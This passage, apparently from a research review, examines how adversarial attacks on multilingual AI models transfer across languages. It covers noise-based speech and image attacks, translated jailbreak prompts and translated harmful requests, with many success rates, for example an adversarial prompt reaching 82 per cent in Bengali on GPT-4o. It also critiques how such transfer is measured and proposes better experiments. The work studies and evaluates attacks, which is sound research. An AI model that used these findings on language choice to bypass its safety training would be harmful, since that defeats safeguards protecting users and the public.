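TPR is the share of real successes that the scoring method recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the TPR were 100 per cent and the FPR 5 per cent, the 23.3 per cent measured in Italian would correspond to a true rate of 19.3 per cent. If the FPR were 20 per cent, the true rate would be only 4.2 per cent, and most of the apparent transfer would be scoring error. The same FPR would lower the English figure only from 86.7 to 83.3 per cent.

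If the error rates are the same in every language, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so scoring errors make the gap look smaller. If the error rates differ, they can produce a gap where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50 per cent and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the judge makes more false positives than false negatives on the first system and the reverse on the second. Two languages could show a false gap for the same reason.

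Clean recordings and random noise of equal strength would both be useful controls. A more precise control, which requires no new attacks, would score the existing outputs against the wrong target. If outputs from an attack aimed at "Shame on you" often pass the threshold for "Don't waste my time anymore", the threshold is too loose.

### Other ways to measure transfer

A baseline-adjusted gap subtracts from each language's success rate the rate at which the model gives the unwanted output in that language without an attack. It measures how much of the difference between seen and unseen languages the attack caused. The adjustment changes the gap only if baselines differ between the two groups, because equal baselines cancel out.

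Baselines can be high. Chouldechova and colleagues point to the 17-method jailbreak study, in which between 31 and 52 per cent of the prompts "succeeded" without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Many of those prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on dating apps. Subtracting a baseline avoids crediting the attack with these successes, but it does not make such prompts a good test.

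The ratio to a native attack, used in the table above, is the share of the achievable success that survives the change of language. Other ratios divide by success in the original language. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) tests whether attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data still work after translation from English into four other languages. In the multilingual models, the translated attacks recovered up to 91.4 per cent as many Twitter handles as the English ones, up to 69.2 per cent as many email addresses and up to 28.6 per cent as many phone numbers.

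Ratios suit this comparison because the types of data leak at different baseline rates, but a small denominator can make transfer look impressive. The multilingual models in the study often leaked less in English than the models trained mostly on English did, so a high retained share did not necessarily mean a large leak.

A transfer matrix records the result for each pair of languages separately, with attack languages as rows and test languages as columns. It can show which languages transfer to which, and whether transfer works equally well in both directions. For single-language attacks on Seamless, Liu and colleagues filled in only the English row and the native diagonal, which is 11 of the 36 cells. They did not test an Italian attack in English, for instance. Without the missing cells, it is unknown whether English is a poor source for Italian or attacks from other languages also transfer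 poorly to Italian.

Leave-one-language-out testing builds the attack on all the languages but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats the process until every language has had its turn. It answers how well an attack built on the available languages is likely to do in another language of a similar sort. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, ran an early version. They attacked an English sentiment classifier by substituting words, and kept only altered reviews that still fooled it after machine translation into two other languages and back. Then they tried a third language:

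| Languages used in the attack | Language left out | Still fooled the classifier (%) | Same attack without the translation step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, German | Spanish | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| French, Spanish | German | 74.1 | 52.0 |
| German, Spanish | French | 67.0 | 50.8 |

The rotation shows that the benefit does not depend on one lucky choice of held-out language. Equally important, the last column shows that about half of the attacks survived translation without any preparation, and the method adds only 16 to 22 points. The seen–unseen gap is less informative here because Bhandari and Chen discarded every candidate that failed, which made seen success 100 per cent. Their classifier also took only English input, so the experiment tests whether translation systems treat a text similarly, not whether a multilingual model does.

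### Number, identity and relatedness

On Seamless, Liu and colleagues always added Mandarin second, German third and French fourth. The table therefore can't show whether the improvement with three attack languages came from the number of languages or from German itself. The final row might reflect French's relatedness to the two languages still unseen, which are also Romance languages, rather than the number of attack languages.

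At a noise limit of 0.1, adding French seemed to help little, but success rates were already high. At 0.01, where there was more room for improvement, adding Mandarin gained 2 cases in Italian and 4 in Spanish, adding German gained 5 and 9, and adding French gained 15 and 9. This looks like an advantage for a related language, although at least part of the effect of French was general, since adding it also gained 9 cases in English and 6 in Mandarin.

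Research on ordinary cross-lingual transfer suggests that relatedness between training and test languages may matter. *Multilingual transfer of acoustic word embeddings* (2021) varied the order in which training languages were added to a model that represents spoken words as vectors, and tested the model on unseen languages, mostly from southern Africa. Performance jumped when the first language related to the test language was added, wherever it came in the sequence. Adding unrelated languages had little effect either way, except early on, when training data was still scarce.

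*How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* (2024) compares the two explanations using the language model BLOOM. On two of three test sets, similarity by common descent usually correlated more strongly with performance than the number of training languages did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the similarity score is a sum over all the training languages and so tends to grow with their number.

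Research on grammar offers the clearest example of how to study relatedness. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that controls a grammatical choice in one language, such as "is" or "are" after an English subject. They then changed the activity along that direction while the model processed another language, and measured whether its choice flipped too. They did this for three constructions in four models, using up to fifteen languages, and tested every pairing of training and test languages for each construction.

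Transfer was consistently well above the controls. In one control, Boguraev and colleagues tried each intervention on an unrelated construction, where it should have no effect, which is similar to scoring a speech attack against the wrong target. Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar grammar. This held at all nine sentence positions they analysed, whereas comparing languages inside and outside a family gave mixed results. Their interventions are not attacks and may transfer for different reasons, but an attack study could use the same analysis.

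### Uncertainty

If the 60 cases in each cell were independent, the 14 successes in Italian would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 35 per cent. The final gap of 5.0 points would have a margin of about 6 points either way, so even under this generous assumption it is indistinguishable from zero. The initial gap of 49.3 points, with a margin of about 10, is clearly real for these recordings and sentences.

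The cases are not independent, however, because each target sentence appears in twelve of them. If the correlation between cases that share a sentence is only 0.2, the 60 cases carry about as much information as 19 independent ones (60 / (1 + 11 × 0.2)). If cases that share a sentence always had the same outcome, the 60 would carry only as much information as five independent cases.

Pooling languages adds to the problem, since the 300 unseen cases in the top row are the same 60 files tested in five languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a close parallel from MGSM, a test with 250 mathematics questions in each of ten languages. Treating its 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Miller's clustered formula, which accounts for correlations between versions of the same question, gave 1.62. By that measure, the 2,500 items were as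 informative as about 700 independent ones.

Reusing the same files does have an advantage when the quantity of interest is a difference. The standard error of a paired difference is:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation

If the files that work well in English also tend to work well in Italian, the correlation is positive and the gap is more certain than it looks from the two separate error bars. Calculating the correlation requires the outcome of every case in both languages, but Liu and colleagues report only totals and averages.

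Standard formulas also become unreliable when samples are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with known true rates and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. The usual 95 per cent interval did so only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 independent items, and less often with fewer. It also has zero width when every attempt succeeds, as when four-language attacks on Canary succeeded in 10 of 10 Spanish cases. For that result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 72 to 100 per cent.

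They also found that clustered standard errors, Miller's remedy, fail when data is scarce. The only method that worked with small clustered samples was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate and those rates vary around a common average. Five target sentences would be a small sample even for this model.

The languages tested are also a sample, and a smaller one. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes what Clark in 1973 named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Two experimenters compare nouns with verbs on a language task, each using their own fixed set of words. One finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns, and the other finds one for verbs. Both results may be correct for the words chosen, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Likewise, testing even thousands of recordings in Italian and Spanish would only make the figures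 for those two languages more precise.

Those two languages are also not independent of each other. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that languages may resemble one another because of shared ancestry or contact between speakers (Galton's problem), so statistical tests that assume independent observations need adjusting. Five of the six languages in the Seamless experiment are Indo-European, and all six have plenty of text and speech for training. In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) found that a skewed choice of languages can lead researchers to overestimate how well a model performs across languages, and an attack study can overestimate transfer in the same way.

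### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A small extension of the existing work would help separate the effect of language relatedness from that of the number of languages used to build an attack. Liu and colleagues have results in Italian for an attack built on English, Mandarin and German, none of which is a Romance language. These could be compared with results for an attack built only on French, which is closely related to Italian. If the French attack did better, relatedness would be the likelier explanation, and if it did much worse, the number of languages would be.

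Six languages give 62 possible attack sets that leave at least one language out, and the Seamless experiment used four of them. Running all 62 would show the effect of adding each language at every point in the sequence. For Italian, researchers could compare pairs of attack languages that include French or Spanish with pairs that do not. But six languages are too few for general conclusions, and relatedness would mean little more than belonging to the same branch, Romance or Germanic.

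A better pool might have fifteen languages, three from each of five groups, such as Romance, Slavic, Turkic, Dravidian and Bantu. The evaluator would set aside one language from each group as a permanent test language and build attacks only from the other ten. In *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and Schlichtkrull (2024) developed a systematic way to choose a varied sample and found that it produced more diverse selections than earlier methods.

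The attack sets could contain one, two or four languages, with each language appearing equally often at each size. An attack built on Spanish and Turkish would then be related when tested in Italian and unrelated when tested in Tamil. Because both tests use the same attack, a difference between their results could not come from one attack being stronger overall. It could still come from Italian being easier to attack than Tamil, so the evaluator would also need native attacks in both languages, and other attack sets that are related to Tamil but not to Italian.

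Every optimisation should run for the same number of steps, whatever the number of languages. A noise limit that keeps success rates in the middle of the scale would make improvements easier to see. Using sixty target sentences, and each of twelve recordings five times, would take the same number of optimisations per attack set as using five sentences with twelve recordings each, but the results would depend much less on individual sentences. Clean audio, random noise and mismatched targets would serve as baselines.

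To analyse the results, the evaluator could adapt the mixed-effects model that Boguraev and colleagues used. Theirs predicts transfer from the grammatical distance between two languages and the size of the model, while allowing each training language, test language and model to have its own general level. A version for attacks might be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ log n + β₂ d + a + t + s + c

Here p is the probability of success, n is the number of attack languages, and d is the distance from the test language to the nearest attack language. The other terms adjust for the particular attack languages (a), the test language (t), the target sentence (s) and the carrier recording (c). It would be sensible to add a term for the amount of training data in each language, since related languages may have similar amounts.

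Larger attack sets are more likely to contain a close relative of the test language, so *n* and *d* would be correlated without a balanced design. This design includes large sets with no close relative and small sets with one, so β₁ and β₂ can be estimated separately. A positive β₁ would mean that more languages help even at the same distance, and a negative β₂ would mean that closer languages help even at the same number. If *a* varied widely, some languages would be better than others for building attacks, for reasons that neither number nor distance explains.

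## Adversarial images made in one language and tested in others

A photograph of a dog on a beach has no language, unlike an altered recording, which always has a carrier language. Language enters an attack on such a photograph only through the prompt and the caption used to compute the loss, so an evaluator can change the language and keep everything else the same. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (June 2026), Malik, Naseer and Khan attacked PALO and PARROT, two models that answer questions about pictures in several languages, and tested each altered image in languages they had not used to make it.

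### Making and testing the images

PALO and PARROT both follow the design of LLaVA, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder, CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions and turns each picture into a sequence of feature vectors. A small network converts these vectors into a form the language model can process, and the language model then generates the answer. PALO uses Llama 2 7B, which was trained mostly on English text, and PARROT uses Qwen 1.5 7B, which is strong in English and Chinese.

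The benchmark covers Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. Malik and colleagues tested each model in the languages its developers had trained it on, which were ten of these for PALO and six for PARROT. Several language models translated the original English captions and questions, two of the same models translated the results back into English as a check, and native or proficient speakers chose the final versions.

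Lightly rewritten, the attack on captions is:

δ_s = arg max J( f(i + δ, p_s), y_s ), with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255

Here i is the original image, p_s is a captioning prompt in the attack language s, and y_s is the correct caption in that language. The model is f, and J is the same cross-entropy loss as in the speech attack. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a change of 8 is hard to see. The attacker searches over 100 steps for the noise that makes the correct caption least probable.

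Liu and colleagues minimised the loss on an insult they had chosen. Malik and colleagues instead used an untargeted attack, which maximises the loss on the correct description and succeeds if the model gives any wrong one.

To test the noise in another language t, they give the model the same altered image with a prompt in t and measure how far the score falls:

drop(s, t) = score of the caption for i in t − score of the caption for i + δ_s in t

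GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each caption from 1 to 10 against a reference in the same language, so the scores depend on how well the model handles that language. PALO's transfer matrix covers ten languages, and 90 of its 100 cells are cross-language tests, in which an attack made in one language is tested in another. PARROT's matrix covers six languages, and 30 of its 36 cells are cross-language tests. For single-language attacks, this coverage is far more complete than the speech experiment's.

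### Short captions and long answers

Malik and colleagues tested short captions on 500 photographs each from COCO and Flickr30k. On both collections, scores fell heavily for every pairing of attack language and test language. Even noise optimised in Bengali spoiled captions in English and French.

Noise optimised against a Bengali caption could succeed by making PALO answer in English, because English words are very improbable when the reference is Bengali. But that noise would leave English captions intact, so the Bengali result rules out language switching as the main way the attack works.

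Malik and colleagues also scored English captions with CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with human ones and gives extra weight to distinctive phrases. This measures the English column of the matrix more precisely. Attacks built in English lowered the scores most. Attacks built in Chinese and other languages that the models know well also caused large drops, and those built in lower-resource languages caused smaller ones.

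The English attacks were tested in the language they were made in, so part of their lead may be an ordinary seen–unseen gap. That gap cannot explain why Chinese attacks did more damage than Bengali ones, since both were tested outside their own language. Malik and colleagues say that attacks from weaker languages transfer less strongly. These attacks may instead be weaker everywhere, including in their own language. If a model writes poor Bengali, its predictions of Bengali words may depend less on the image, and the gradients would then be less useful for finding changes to the image that disrupt those predictions. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing each attack's effect in English with its effect in its own language.

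The long answers come from LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 questions about 24 varied images. Attacks again transferred widely on both models, but the attack language mattered much less on PALO than on PARROT. On PARROT, attacks made in English and Chinese were the strongest, and these were also the most vulnerable test languages. On PALO, noise made in several low-resource languages transferred very well.

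Malik and colleagues suggest that every attack on PALO is strong because long reference answers give the optimisation more words to work with. If so, every attack on PARROT should also have been strong, but not all of them were. With only 24 images, the difference between the models may also be partly due to chance. Repeating the attack on PALO with reference answers cut to the length of a caption would test the suggestion.

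### A shared weakness, but in what?

Malik and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits a multimodal representation that the languages share. This could mean that the attack acts on meanings that the language model represents in the same way for Bengali and French. It could also mean only that the model relies on the same corrupted image in both languages.

The second explanation doesn't depend on any multilingual property of the model. The image encoder never receives the prompt, so it produces the same damaged features whatever language the user writes in. PARROT has an adapter that adjusts the features to suit the prompt's text, but it has to start from the damaged ones. If the features no longer show a dog, the model can't describe the dog correctly in any language.

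Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, attacked the encoder alone, using noise that turned the features of each part of the image as far as possible from their original direction. Their objective used no caption, prompt or language model. Across three models, the average CIDEr score on COCO fell from 104.8 to 5.8 at a noise limit of 4/255, half the limit that Malik and colleagues allowed. On one LLaVA model, the encoder attack reduced the score to 7.1, compared with 13.1 for an attack on the whole model that used correct captions and the same search algorithm as Malik and colleagues. A combination of attacks that needed more computation reduced it to 3.1.

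They also proved that the connecting network cannot filter out the damage if it is linear. With z for the encoder's features, m for the features that reach the language model, and σ for the smallest singular value of the connecting network's weights:

‖change in m‖ ≥ σ × ‖change in z‖

For a LLaVA model, they estimate σ at about 0.6, so at least three-fifths of the change gets through. The bound covers only the size of the change, not how the language model will respond to it.

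*Robust-LLaVA*, earlier work by some of the same researchers, also suggests that the encoder affects robustness. LLaVA-style models became more robust when they used encoders hardened against adversarial images.

Other results from Mei and colleagues fit less well with the idea that the noise simply ruins the image. Noise optimised on the whole model to spoil captions did little harm to its answers to questions about the same image, and noise optimised to spoil answers did little harm to captions. Such noise apparently damages the information one task needs and leaves much of the rest intact. But captions in French and Bengali need roughly the same information about what is in the picture. An attack that transfers poorly from captions to questions could therefore still transfer well between languages, without relying on shared meanings in the language model.

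The models also remain coherent when given the altered images. In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, a Chinese attack changed the description from a man holding a shirt behind a yellow taxi to an elderly woman riding a bicycle on the back of a large car. The new description was fluent and detailed, and it still included a yellow car. The language model seems to have written a sensible description of a scene that the features only vaguely suggested.

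### Controls for a damaged picture

The obvious control is an encoder-only attack, evaluated in all the same languages. The evaluator would adjust that attack's noise limit until English caption quality fell as much as it does under the caption attack, then compare the drops in Bengali, French and the other languages. If those drops also matched, the language used in the caption attack's objective would have had no effect that general damage to the encoder's output could not produce. Malik and colleagues do not include this control; they compare altered images with unaltered ones, and leave for future work whether failures arise in the encoder, the connecting network or the language model.

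Their existing matrices could answer a narrower question. If each attack language simply produces more or less damage, and each test language is simply more or less sensitive to it, the results should fit:

drop(s, t) ≈ a_s + b_t

where a_s is the strength of noise made in s and b_t is the sensitivity of captions in t. Larger drops on the diagonal than this predicts would mean that part of the attack is specific to its own language. A good fit would not distinguish broken pictures from shared meanings, because both predict one. The noise limit is also a problem. Encoder attacks had already removed about 90 per cent of the CIDEr score at 2/255, a quarter of the limit used here, so there may be little room left for languages to differ. A lower limit would make the comparison more sensitive.

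A targeted attack would rule out the possibility that the noise merely damages the image features. The attacker could optimise a kitchen photograph until PALO described a horse in Bengali, then ask about it in French. If PALO described a horse again, the attack would have transferred, but the noise might have made the encoder's features resemble those of a real horse, which PALO could describe in any language. The result would therefore tell us little about how the language model relates Bengali to French. A better target would be a sentence that describes no possible picture, like the insults in the speech attack.

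Some evidence suggests that the language model has more influence over targeted attacks. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL 7B describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." They counted 38 successes and classed 153 images as resistant. They also tracked how highly the model ranked the word "coconut" among its 152,064 tokens, from the point where the image features enter the language model to its last layer.

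| Average change in the rank of "coconut" | Successful images | Resistant images (sample of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| On entering the language model | up 5,724 places | up 3,619 places |
| At the last layer | up 3,754 places | down 1,580 places |

The noise initially moved both groups towards the target, but the language model then reversed this shift for the resistant images. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model determines whether the attack succeeds. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one target, and the successful images started closer to the target. One measurement also looks doubtful. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, altered or not, which would be strange if the model were using the image at that step. Still, if the language model can suppress a targeted message, it might do so in one language and not in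 another, even when the features are identical. It would have much less to suppress with untargeted noise.

### The visual jailbreak test

Malik and colleagues ran a targeted attack using sentences that do not describe an image. They started from an image of random noise and, with no limit on the changes, optimised it for 5,000 steps to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then gave the model this image with 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled the answers.

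PALO gave substantial numbers of unsafe answers in every language, including Urdu and Bengali. PARROT's rates were highest in English and Portuguese. Malik and colleagues list jailbreaking among the tasks in which attacks transfer between languages, but their experiment cannot support that claim. They translated both the 66 sentences and the 1,200 prompts into each attack language, so an image optimised in Urdu was tested only on Urdu prompts. These are native attacks, the diagonal of a transfer matrix. The results do show that attacks optimised on 66 sentences generalise to a much larger set of prompts in the same language.

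The missing cells could be filled without new optimisation because the images already exist. Testing each image with prompts in the other nine of PALO's ten languages would take 90 further evaluations. Running the same prompts with a harmless image would give the baseline rate of toxic answers, which matters because the prompts are meant to provoke toxic answers on their own.

### Images that lengthen the answer

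In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did run a cross-language test of an effect that has no visual counterpart. The noise they add to an image makes a model write far more than it should, which wastes its operator's computing power. The noise lowers the probability of the token that ends an answer and steers the model towards repetition. The researchers optimised images for Qwen2.5-VL 3B with the English question "What is shown in this image?" and then asked for a description in other words and other languages.

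| Prompt | Tokens, unaltered image | Tokens, altered image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original English question | 68 | 2,048 (the maximum) | 30.2 |
| A reworded English request | 96 | 552 | 5.7 |
| The same request in Chinese | 118 | 682 | 5.8 |
| The same request in French | 107 | 614 | 5.8 |
| The same request in Japanese | 133 | 579 | 4.3 |

Rewording the question in English weakened the effect as much as asking it in Chinese, which reduced it from thirtyfold to sixfold. French weakened the effect no more than the English rewording did, and Japanese only slightly more. An evaluator who compared Chinese only with the original question might well blame the change of language for the drop. Translating a prompt also changes its wording, so a reworded prompt in the attack language is a useful control.

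Simple damage to the image is an unlikely explanation, because random noise of the same strength hardly changed the length of English answers. The model ends its answers with the same token in every language, so an attack on that token can cross languages without relying on shared meaning. The images also lengthened answers to questions unrelated to the picture. When Fu and colleagues asked in English for the largest ocean on Earth, the average answer grew from 18 tokens to 158.

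### Safety-by-failure

Malik and colleagues' other main finding comes from a test without adversarial noise. They asked the models 1,680 harmful questions in each language, with a plain black image attached, and had GPT-4.1 Nano label the answers safe or unsafe. PALO's unsafe rate was between 0.24 and 0.33 in well-covered languages such as English, Spanish, French and Chinese, but only 0.06 in Bengali and 0.04 in Urdu.

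In these figures, PALO looks safest in the languages it knows least. Malik and colleagues call this safety-by-failure, meaning that the model looks safe only because it did not understand the request. If PALO were recognising and rejecting the harmful questions, its refusal rate in Bengali and Urdu should have been high, but it was low. Instead, it often gave no relevant answer. When asked in Urdu about evading taxes, it repeated that there was a large black image in the picture. The scoring rule also makes PALO look safer, because Malik and colleagues told the judge to count meaningless or repetitive text as safe.

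A simple product shows how the unsafe rate can mislead:

unsafe rate = share of requests understood × share of those that the model obeys

If PALO obeys 30 per cent of the harmful requests it understands, whatever the language, an unsafe rate of 0.06 in Bengali would mean that it understood one request in five. If it understood every request, the same rate would mean that it obeyed only 6 per cent of them. Improving the model's Bengali would make it dangerous only in the first case.

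The tests with harmful text inside an image offer more direct evidence. With English text, unsafe rates reached 0.35 for PALO and 0.39 for PARROT. With Bengali, Hindi or Urdu text, PALO's rate fell to between 0.00 and 0.04, and again it hardly ever refused. Malik and colleagues then left the text in the image unchanged but asked the accompanying harmless question in English, and unsafe rates rose in several languages. Because the harmful text was the same in both conditions, the earlier low rates were at least partly due to poor comprehension.

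Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data throughout its training, showed the opposite pattern on the text-only questions. Its unsafe rate was 0.03 in English, 0.13 in Hindi and 0.16 in Bengali. Malik and colleagues infer that it understands all these languages but that its safety training is weaker in some. That is plausible, though the models differ in many other ways. The refusal figures do not fully support their description of its safety as genuine. For harmful text in images, Qwen3-VL refused 4 to 21 per cent of the time and gave unsafe answers 5 to 16 per cent of the time, so at least 63 per cent of its answers were neither. Some of these were presumably sensible replies, since the benchmark includes requests for medical and legal advice, but others may have been further failures to understand.

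Low-resource languages do not always look safer. *Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič) found that presenting harmful prompts as images of text made attacks more successful and refusals rarer, most of all in lower-resource languages such as Slovenian, Czech and Valencian. This kind of attack works only if the model can read the text, and PALO mostly could not read Bengali or Urdu text in images. *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of attacks on models that accept images, also reports that low-resource translations made several model families more vulnerable. It suggests that another pattern in its results may arise because the models understand some languages poorly or because they refuse by default when the language is unfamiliar.

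The same two explanations apply whenever an attack has a low success rate in an unseen language. Counting refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant answers separately would help distinguish them, as would asking harmless questions of similar difficulty in that language. If the model cannot explain how to file a tax return in Urdu, we can't infer anything about its safeguards from its failure to explain tax evasion.

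A model can also seem more robust in a language it understands poorly in the captioning tests, where an attack succeeds by lowering caption quality. For example, if PALO's captions for unaltered images scored 8 out of 10 in English and 3 in Bengali, an attack could lower the English score by 7 points but the Bengali score by only 2, because the lowest possible score is 1.

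## Jailbreak prompts built in English and tested in other languages

To test an English jailbreak prompt in another language, the evaluator has to decide which parts to translate. A typical prompt contains a harmful request and a wrapper of other text that helps the request get past the model's safety training. Translating only the request produces a mixed-language prompt, while translating both replaces the words that the attacker optimised.

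### Two methods in ten languages

In November 2025, three researchers compared two existing jailbreak methods in English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. One method restates a harmful request as an expression in formal logic, and the other places the request inside an adversarial prompt from earlier work. The researchers tested requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Llama and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They also ran the requests unmodified to get a baseline rate for every model and language.

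All six models received the same version of the adversarial prompt, which was optimised for GPT-4o. The results on GPT-4o therefore test transfer between languages, while those on Llama or Qwen also depend on transfer between models. Comparing languages within a single model removes only part of this problem. A prompt tuned to GPT-4o might happen to work better on Llama in English than in Telugu, and the drop would look like a failure to transfer between languages.

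Wording alone can change how often the logic method produces unsafe answers. Its expressions combine symbols, which are the same in every language, with ordinary words that name things and actions. The researchers replaced those words with synonyms in the same language, which leaves the logic unchanged. On GPT-4o with HarmBench, the rate of unsafe answers changed by 6 to 30 percentage points depending on the language, and by 16.5 on average. Since translation also replaces every word, a difference of 15 points between two languages could come from vocabulary. The researchers ran the synonym test only on the logic method, so the adversarial prompt may be more or less sensitive to wording.

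### Higher success outside English

On GPT-4o with HarmBench, the adversarial prompt succeeded in 15.0 per cent of English cases and in an average of 29.9 per cent across the other nine languages, so the seen–unseen gap is −14.9 points. The gap could not be negative if it measured only how much of an attack is lost in a new language, so something else must have lowered the success rate in English or raised it in the other languages.

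GPT-4o's safety training is probably strongest in English, and OpenAI may also have trained the model against a prompt that had been public for some time. The English prompt can work, since it succeeded in 99.0 per cent of cases on the smaller Qwen2.5, a model it was not optimised for.

The results also vary widely around the average, from 5.0 per cent in Turkish to 82.0 per cent in Bengali. Without Bengali, the average falls to 23.4 per cent across the remaining eight languages, and the gap shrinks to −8.4 points. Turkish has a positive gap of 10 points. An attacker who switched from English to a random language on this list would do better on average, but could easily do worse.

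The 200 HarmBench requests per language make each of these percentages fairly precise, but all 200 used the same adversarial prompt. The Bengali figure is therefore strong evidence about how that prompt performs, but much weaker evidence about Bengali in general. Testing several independent translations of the prompt in each language would show how much the figure depends on a translator's choices.

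### What the model does without an attack

The smaller Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, shows why a baseline is necessary. These are its rates of unsafe answers on HarmBench, in per cent, with gaps in percentage points:

| | English | Telugu | English minus Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 11.5 | 47.5 | −36.0 |
| With the adversarial prompt | 99.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 |
| Increase | 87.5 | 10.5 | 77.0 |

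With the jailbreak prompt, Qwen gave unsafe answers to 58.0 per cent of the Telugu requests, but it gave unsafe answers to nearly half of them without any attack, so the prompt added only 10.5 points. The 41-point gap in success rates therefore understates the difference in the attack's effect, which is 77 points.

The attack was less effective in Telugu than in English, even allowing for the smaller number of Telugu cases that were safe beforehand. It made 99 per cent of the safe English cases unsafe, but only a net 20 per cent of the safe Telugu ones. The net figure might hide larger changes in both directions, if the adversarial prompt led Qwen to answer some requests but misunderstand others that it would otherwise have answered. Comparing the outcomes for each request with and without the attack would show whether this happened.

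Qwen's figures are an extreme case of a pattern the researchers report across the experiment, in which high-resource languages tended to be safer under plain requests but more vulnerable under attack. They attribute this to models interpreting unusual prompts better in languages they handle well, while safety training in those languages does not cover such prompts. On this account, a plain request in Telugu often gets through because the model has learned little about refusing in that language, and a complicated prompt adds little because the model has trouble following it.

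Scores on a translated multiple-choice knowledge test support this account. The smaller Qwen2.5 answered 72 per cent of questions correctly in English, 45 per cent in Bengali and 35 per cent in Swahili, while guessing would score about 25 per cent. GPT-4o scored 87, 76 and 73 per cent in the same languages. It can follow an elaborate prompt in Bengali, the language in which the adversarial prompt succeeded most. The reversal therefore depends on the model as well as the language, and GPT-4o's results with this prompt do not fit it. The researchers conclude that no language is the safest across all models and methods.

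They reported only how many answers were unsafe, not how many were invalid, so a low unsafe rate in Swahili could be another case of safety-by-failure.

### Language distance and comprehension

If comprehension matters this much, the distance between two languages may be a poor predictor of where harmful requests succeed. In *Além da Distância Linguística* ("Beyond Linguistic Distance", 2026), da Silva and Westphall tested three hypotheses they had fixed in advance. They expected requests to succeed more often in languages further from the one a model specialises in, and less often in languages the model handles well. They also expected distance to be the stronger and steadier predictor. The results supported none of these hypotheses.

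They tested eight assistants specialised in Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian. For each language, they chose one model with little documented safety training, labelled weak, and one that was newer or better documented, labelled strong. They machine-translated about 310 harmful English requests for use in thirteen languages, then translated the answers back into English for scoring. Because they applied no optimised attack, their success rates are baseline rates for translated requests. The table gives some of these rates in per cent.

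| Model | Specialised in | English | Own language | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui 7B (weak) | Portuguese | 98 | 92 | 9 |
| Sabiá-3 (strong) | Portuguese | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| LLaMAntino-2 (weak) | Italian | 65 | 67 | 3 |
| LLaMAntino-3 ANITA (strong) | Italian | 1 | 8 | 41 |
| GPT-SW3 (weak) | Swedish | 73 | 59 | 3 |
| AI Sweden Llama 3 (strong) | Swedish | 72 | 73 | 9 |
| BgGPT 7B (weak) | Bulgarian | 94 | 90 | 13 |
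| BgGPT Gemma 2 (strong) | Bulgarian | 11 | 9 | 18 |

Five models gave harmful answers to most English requests but to few Swahili ones. The other three gave far fewer harmful answers in English, but more in Swahili than in English. The first five probably understood little Swahili, while the other three understood it but had not learned to refuse in it. Poor translation alone cannot explain this, because all eight models received the same Swahili requests and their rates of harmful answers moved in opposite directions.

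Da Silva and Westphall estimated the effects of distance and comprehension together with a mixed-effects model. Lightly rewritten, it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = δ + β₁ × distance + β₂ × comprehension + r + l

Here p is the probability of a harmful answer, δ is each assistant's general level, and r and l adjust for the request and language. Distance comes from a database of linguistic features. The comprehension score, called specialisation in the paper, combines the assistant's accuracy on a reading test with how consistently its answers matched those it gave in its own language.

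An increase of one standard deviation in distance multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 0.89, the opposite of the predicted direction. The same increase in comprehension multiplied the odds by 3.1, which fits the idea that a model has to understand a request before it can obey it. Comprehension correlated positively with harmful answers in Sagui (0.86) but negatively in Sabiá-3 (−0.67), so a single coefficient for all eight models averages over opposite patterns.

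The prediction may have failed partly because of the distance measure. It places Norwegian further from Portuguese than Arabic or Swahili are, although Norwegian and Portuguese are both Indo-European. It also measures distance from the language a model specialises in, whereas the attacker's requests were originally in English. The experiment therefore does not settle whether an optimised attack transfers more easily to a related language, which the speech experiments also left open.

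### Translating a finished attack

*PHANTOM* tests translations of real attacks on nine open-weight vision-language models, the newest of which, Qwen3.6, dates from April 2026. The figures are success rates in per cent. The first column, which the paper calls the baseline, gives the rate for the untranslated attack, not the rate without an attack.

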